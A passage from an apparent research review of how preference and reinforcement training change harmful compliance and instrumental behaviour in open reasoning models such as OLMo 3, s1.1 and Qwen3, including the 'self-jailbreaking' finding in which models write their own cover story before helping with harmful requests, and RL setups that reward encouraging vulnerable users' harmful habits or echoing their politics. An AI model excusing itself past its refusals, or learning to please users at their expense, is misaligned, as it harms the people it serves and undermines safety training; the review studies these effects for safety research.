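| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
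| RL step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 65.8% |
| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RL step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| RL step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 80.3% |
| RL final | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, a peak near step 200 and then a decline. The decline is well supported. Between the supervised and final checkpoints, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and 3 changed the other way (exact McNemar test, p = 0.02). The fall was larger from the DPO checkpoint, where reinforcement learning began, with the number of positive tasks dropping from 29 to 9.

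The early rise looks more doubtful. The peak at step 200 rests on a single checkpoint, since the rates at steps 175 and 275 were 34.2% and 38.2%. The two judges also agreed least at that checkpoint, on barely more than half of the tasks. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the DPO rate. A simpler reading is that preference training caused the whole rise, and that the rate then stayed level for about 450 steps before falling steadily.

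Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so the judges may often have read only the beginning of a trace. If reinforcement learning changed how traces begin, for example by making the model restate the task at greater length, the measured rate could fall without any change in what the model would eventually propose.

Alparslan and colleagues tested whether the wording of the tasks could explain the trajectory. They labeled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and removed the direction in the scores that best separated these prompts from the rest. The average score was unchanged to three decimals at each of the 16 checkpoints. They take this as evidence that tone doesn't drive the result, but if they centred the scores at each checkpoint before removing the direction, the averages would have stayed the same whether or not tone mattered. Splitting the curve by type of prompt would be more informative.

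For the 32B model, the paper tests only the supervised and final checkpoints. The rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, with 17 tasks changing in that direction and 7 in the other. The paper's one-sided tests on the continuous scores give p-values of about 0.03, while an exact two-sided test on the yes/no labels gives 0.06. The larger model's rate probably fell too, but two checkpoints can't show whether it also stayed level first.

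### The same design with harmful requests

Most of this design would work unchanged for tracking refusal. The 13 intermediate checkpoints are public, and the same prompts, decoding and judge can be used for all of them. Six of them lie in the first 200 steps, where a fast change would be easiest to miss. The main changes would be more prompts, a higher token limit and several sampled replies in place of one greedy reply. With the 1,636 prompts that Latif and colleagues used and four replies to each, all 16 checkpoints would require about 105,000 replies. The roleplay attacks would also be worth adding, given how much DPO weakened OLMo 3 against them.

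The InstrumentalEval result doesn't apply to refusal of harmful requests. The benchmark measures what a model proposes to do when a scenario gives it the role of an agent with a goal, and no user in the conference task asks for a phishing email. A model could stop proposing covert plans but keep writing phishing emails, or do the reverse.

Harmful compliance and instrumental behaviour moved in the same direction across the released stages. On SORRY-Bench, the 7B Think model's unsafe rate, like its instrumental rate, rose during DPO and was below its supervised level by the end of reinforcement learning. On AILuminate, though, the final unsafe rate was still above the supervised level, while the instrumental rate finished at less than half of its supervised level. Harmful compliance may also have stayed near its DPO level for several hundred steps before it fell, but this would need testing.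 If so, a developer who stopped at step 400 would have released a model with nearly all of the weakness DPO introduced.

### Three more weeks of training

The 32B Think models in OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 come from the same reinforcement learning run, so comparing them tests the effect of training duration more cleanly than most comparisons do. OLMo 3's model is from step 750. Ettinger and colleagues continued the run to step 2,300 on the same prompts and released the result as OLMo 3.1. They stopped because they ran out of computing time, while performance was still improving.

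| 32B Think | After DPO | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat quality) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Between the two releases the safety score rose by 14.8 points, more than any other benchmark except IFBench. Ettinger and colleagues discuss the gains in math, reasoning and instruction following but not this one. The score rose by about half a point per 100 steps up to step 750 and by nearly a full point per 100 steps after that, with no sign of a plateau. Three measurements are too few to show whether the gain was gradual or came in one stretch.

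Growing evaluation awareness can explain very little of the 14.8-point rise. Doubling the share of responses that mention a test from 3% to 6% adds 0.54 points, given the 18-point gap between those responses and the rest. That is under 4% of the rise. To produce the whole rise at that gap, the share would have to increase by 82 percentage points.

The makeup of the score matters more. It combines tests of refusal, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and social bias with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. A rise could therefore mean that the model declines more harmful requests, that it declines fewer harmless ones, or that only its results on the other tests improved. Latif and colleagues' results don't settle which, because they tested only the 7B models and did not measure over-refusal. Ai2 could settle it by publishing the scores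 for the separate tests at steps 750 and 2,300.

A second extension at 7B, AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, comes from the Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, not Ai2, despite its name. According to the model card, the lab trained the finished 7B Think model for about 1,850 more steps on the original prompts and settings, which included no KL penalty. Each step used 64 prompts with eight answers each, so the extension added about 947,000 sampled answers. The safety score rose from 70.7 to 74.5. Instruction following rose 6.6 points and chat quality fell 10.5.

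The safety score rose by 0.2 points per 100 steps both in the model's original training, which lasted about 1,500 steps, and in the extension. At 7B, then, the rise looks slow and steady over more than 3,300 steps, though this is again based on only three data points.

The same lab trained *OlmoLogic 7B Think* for the same total number of steps, but added logic puzzles to the training data. Its safety score reached 74.0, within half a point of the other extension's, so the gain probably isn't a chance result of one run. Instruction following improved by only 1.7 points, about a quarter as much as in the other run. This is some evidence against explaining the rise in OLMo's safety score by a general improvement in instruction following.

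The 7B gains are less certain because the lab may not have tested the starting model itself. It reports that all its numbers come from a single testing pipeline, but its scores for the starting model match the averages of Ettinger and colleagues' published results to the decimal on safety, chat, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Sampled replies would rarely reproduce five averages exactly. If the lab copied those scores and tested only its own models, a difference in test setup could account for part of a 3-point or 4-point gain. It could hardly account for the 14.8-point difference at 32B, where Ettinger and colleagues tested both versions.

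All of these extensions used the mixed rewards of the Think recipe, and chat quality fell in both of the plain ones. The best available models for studying math or code alone are the 7B RL-Zero math and code versions that Ai2 retrained with more steps and released as OLMo 3.1. Testing the shorter and longer versions on the same harmful prompts would show how longer training affects refusal when only math or only code is rewarded, though only in models that had no refusal training to lose.

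## Harmful compliance in reasoning models of different sizes

Ai2 released OLMo 3 in only two sizes, so it provides little evidence about how model size affects refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) covers a much wider range, comparing nine open reasoning models trained on math and code, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, against ordinary models from the same families. The ordinary models gave harmful help on fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the reasoning models on 60–95%. Very little of this evidence concerns RLVR, because most of the nine reasoning models learned by imitating written solutions.

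### The test and the judge

Yong and Bach used the 313 StrongREJECT prompts but not its rubric. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the reasoning before it. It followed instructions that the UK and US AI safety institutes had used to test OpenAI's o1. A score of 1 means the answer gives no real help, and a 3 means it gives an accurate outline with some specific details.

Any score above 1 counted as harmful, including a 2, which was given for vague general guidance or for a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. This standard is looser than the HarmBench classifier's, which may partly explain why s1.1-32B gave harmful help on at least 60% of prompts here but only 44.1% in Cho and colleagues' test. The two tests also used different prompts.

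Each model reasoned for a fixed 500 tokens before answering. This should avoid the missing answers that complicated the VibeThinker results, but it cuts short models that normally reason for thousands of tokens, and longer reasoning could have led to more refusals or fewer. Yong and Bach also used each developer's recommended system prompt and sampling settings, so the ordinary and reasoning models may have received different instructions. These choices probably can't explain a rise of 55 points or more, but they make it harder to compare the reasoning models with each other.

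Yong and Bach show the rates for all nine models in a bar chart but give an exact figure only for s1.1-7B, 80.2% (251 of the 313 prompts). Every model started below 5% and ended between 60% and 95%, so each rate rose by between 55 and 95 points.

### Sorting the models by training method

The table lists the models by size and by how they were trained to reason. Harmful compliance rises by 55 to 95 points in every model.

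| Parameters | RL only | Written solutions only | Both, or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | | | rStar-Coder-Qwen3 (unknown) |
| 1.5B | Nemotron | | |
| 3.8B | | | Phi-4-mini-reasoning (both) |
| 7–8B | | s1.1-7B, R1-distilled Qwen, R1-distilled Llama | |
| 14B | UniReason | s1.1-14B | |
| 32B | | s1.1-32B | |

Only Nemotron and UniReason bear directly on RLVR, and neither gives a clean before-and-after comparison.

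Yong and Bach compared Nvidia's Nemotron with a Qwen2.5 chat model, but they note that Nvidia began reinforcement learning from a version of Qwen that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Latif and colleagues tested that intermediate model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of the AILuminate prompts and 58.2% of the SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 10.8% and 5.7% for the 1.5B Qwen chat model. Latif and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge from Yong and Bach, but it seems likely that the model had lost most of its tendency to refuse before reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning itself may have changed very little.

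UniReason's developers trained it with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 math problems. Yong and Bach list its starting point only as "Qwen3", which Alibaba released as both pretrained base models and chat models. The "before" rate of under 5% almost certainly comes from a chat model, since Cho and colleagues measured 26.0% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. If reinforcement learning started from a base model instead, as it did in the SimpleRL-Zoo runs that supplied some of UniReason's problems, there was no refusal training to erode, and the measured rise would be a difference between two separate models.

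That would also help explain the size of the rise. In the three runs by Cho and colleagues that started from chat models, harmful compliance rose by at most 4.0 points. A rise of 55 points or more from the same kind of training would be over ten times as large.

The s1.1 models give the best size comparison in the study because the 7B, 14B and 32B versions all started from Qwen2.5 chat models and were trained on the same 1,000 examples. All three ended with harmful compliance above 60%, so having more than four times as many parameters did not preserve refusal. Yong and Bach also trained Llama-3-8B on those examples, and it ended at 81.7%, very close to the 80.2% of s1.1-7B. For this kind of training, the data seems to matter more than the model's family or size.

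The RL models show no trend with size, and two models with doubtful baselines couldn't establish one. The 7B and 32B chat models that Cho and colleagues trained on math are still better evidence about RLVR, and the difference between them was within the noise.

### Why a model that recognizes harm can still help

When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the prompt did not mention security work, and answered the question. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model writes the cover story that an attacker would normally put in the prompt. In other traces, models assumed that the request was for a story or for education, or that the act might be legal in the user's country.

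Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to find these sentences. On 250 traces they labeled by hand, 93.9% of the traces GPT-5 flagged contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of the traces that contained it. Depending on the model, 20–60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one such sentence, so self-jailbreaking does not explain the rest.

Yong and Bach first argue that the models still recognize harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach also asked three reasoning models directly whether each request was safe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. This second result is weaker than it looks, because every prompt in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

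They also argue that reasoning training makes a model more compliant in general. To measure compliance, they used activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. They gave the Qwen chat model 100 questions about safety, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. One set of system prompts instructed the model always to help, and another instructed it always to decline. They took the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts as a direction that represents compliance, so they could score a new activation by how far it lies along that direction.

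At the last token of a harmful prompt, s1.1-7B scored well above the chat model it came from, mainly in the later layers. s1.1-7B had not yet written any reasoning at that point, so training had changed how it processed the request itself.

Yong and Bach used a similar method to build a second direction, which measures whether the model treats a request as harmful. Across 102 hand-labeled cases, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. They returned to the same point in each trace and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The rewritten sentences lowered the compliance score by only 0.2 and raised the perceived-harm score by only 0.1. Everything earlier in the trace was identical, so this is good evidence that the excuse itself caused the shift.

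To see whether the shift affects the answer, they added the perceived-harm direction back into the model's activations immediately after the excuse. Without this intervention, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. The model refused more often as they strengthened the intervention.

The perceived-harm score depends on how the researchers compute the direction. Before the reasoning starts, harmful prompts score as safe if the direction comes from the model's responses and as unsafe if it comes from the prompts. The absolute scores therefore mean little, but the drop at the excuses appears with both versions.

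An excuse in the reasoning doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples added to its original 1,000, and harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. About 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences. Its compliance score also fell, which suggests that the general shift toward compliance matters more than the excuses.

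These measurements come from s1.1-7B, which learned from written solutions, so they don't show that RLVR works the same way. Phrases typical of the excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", did not appear in that model's training data, so it probably didn't learn the excuses by copying. UniReason also wrote such excuses, so the pattern isn't limited to models trained on written solutions. Computing the compliance score at each checkpoint of an RLVR run to look for the same shift would take little compute, because it requires only the prompts, with no replies to generate or judge.

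### Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off

Reasoning can also change a model's answers without further training. The Qwen3 chat models have a thinking mode in which they write a reasoning trace before answering. Latif and colleagues tested four model sizes with this mode off and on, using the same 1,636 prompts from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench and the same judge for the final answers.

| Size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Difference on prompts answered in both modes |
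|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 points |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 points |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 points |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

At each size, both modes use the same weights, so the difference measures the effect of reasoning at test time, not the effect of more training. Thinking raised the rate at all four sizes, though the 8B difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0535).

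With thinking off, the unsafe rate fell from 47.1% at 0.6B to 18.3% at 8B, though the 8B model did slightly worse than the 4B model in both modes. Latif and colleagues ran the 4B and 8B models in a compressed 4-bit form and the two smaller ones at 16 bits, so compression could account for some of the difference between 1.7B and 4B. The larger models were no safer when requests were reworded in the most effective style, which raised compliance to 92.6–95.3% with thinking off and 97.9–99.1% with thinking on across all four sizes.

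The relationship with size is even less regular across model families. On AILuminate, the Qwen2.5 chat models gave unsafe answers 10.8% of the time at 1.5B and 15.5% at 3B, while the Llama-3.2-3B chat model did so 21.8% of the time. The VibeThinker reasoning models gave unsafe answers 54.5% of the time at 1.5B and 18.3% at 3B, although the 3B model left more than a third of the prompts unanswered.

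Switching on thinking has an effect of 1.7 to 9.2 points, much smaller than the rises of at least 55 points that Yong and Bach found. The prompts and judges differ, but this suggests that writing out reasoning isn't enough to cause a rise that large, and that most of the rise came from earlier changes to the weights. The higher compliance score of s1.1-7B before it starts reasoning also suggests this.

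A chat model may answer directly at the start of RLVR and reason at length by the end, so part of any rise in harmful compliance could come from reasoning at test time. Researchers could check this by testing every checkpoint twice, once normally and once with an empty reasoning section. A rise that appeared in both tests would have to come from some other change in the model.

### Models that start level and then diverge

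Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GRPO to train eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The training was on-policy, meaning each model learned only from its own answers. The rewards came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, not from math or code. It played the user and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 10, how satisfied the user would be with each answer.

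Half of the simulated users were "gameable": they preferred answers that would harm them in the long run, such as encouragement to start smoking. The other half generally wanted sound or balanced answers. The researchers built three environments:

- **Therapy Talk:** the model is a therapy chatbot for people with ongoing problems such as heavy drinking.
- **Action Advice:** the model is a general assistant, and users ask whether to start something risky.
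- **Political QA:** users ask about politics, and the gameable ones want the model to agree with them.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The main measure, the harm gap, is the average score for gameable users minus the average for the others. For the trained models, Eshuijs and colleagues used the largest gap reached at any point in training. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to +1, between the harm gap and model size.

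| Environment | Size and harm gap before training | Size and largest harm gap during training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.54 | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | −0.49 | +0.81 |
| Political QA | −0.43 | +0.72 |

Before training, larger models had somewhat smaller gaps in all three environments, though with only eleven models none of these correlations was statistically significant. During training, larger models became less harmful than small ones in Therapy Talk but more harmful in the other two environments, the opposite of what one would predict from the gaps before training. The Political QA result is the least robust, since leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12.

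Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the environments. When they told the Action Advice model that it was a therapist, the link between larger size and more harm disappeared. When they also described the users' vulnerabilities explicitly and removed the differences in writing style between the two kinds of users, the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing subtle signs that a user wants approval.

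In Therapy Talk, size alone did not protect the models. Two 7B base models, which had no safety training, developed harm gaps about as large as those of the smallest chat models. Therapy Talk's explanation is that GRPO can reinforce only what a model already writes, so a chat model that almost never encourages drinking produces little harmful text to reward. That protection doesn't apply to RLVR, because a math run never samples replies to harmful requests.

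The size correlations don't apply to RL on math and code either, because they come from training that sometimes directly rewarded harmful encouragement. One warning about the harmful-compliance rate at step 0 still applies, because a model can have a rate near zero whether it refuses firmly or only just refuses.

Suppose a model's chance of complying with a harmful request is 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is a safety margin that training can reduce. Model A has a margin of 10 and model B a margin of 5. For simplicity, each model's margin is the same for every prompt, and the same training lowers both margins by 4.

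| | Margin at step 0 | Compliance at step 0 | Margin after training | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0.005% | 6 | 0.2% |
| Model B | 5 | 0.7% | 1 | 26.9% |

At step 0, the expected number of harmful replies to the 313 prompts is zero for model A and about two for model B, a difference that could easily be chance. After identical training, one model still refuses almost every prompt and the other complies with more than a quarter of them. Something similar may have happened with Lu and colleagues' two 1B models, which started with similar refusal rates that then fell by very different amounts.

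Eshuijs and colleagues tried a more sensitive test at step 0, but it did not reveal the hidden margin. They measured how improbable harmful replies were, compared with safe ones, under each model before training. Within a family, more capable models nearly always assigned harmful replies a lower relative probability, even in the two environments where larger models later became more harmful. Scores on standard jailbreak tests taken before training were no better at predicting the final harm gap, with correlations between −0.09 and +0.21.

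Testing partway through training can also mislead. In Therapy Talk, the 4B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen1.5 all began with a harm gap of zero. The 4B model's gap stayed flat for the first 150 of 300 steps, so a test at that point would have shown no problem. The gap then rose sharply and ended above those of the 0.5B and 1.8B models.
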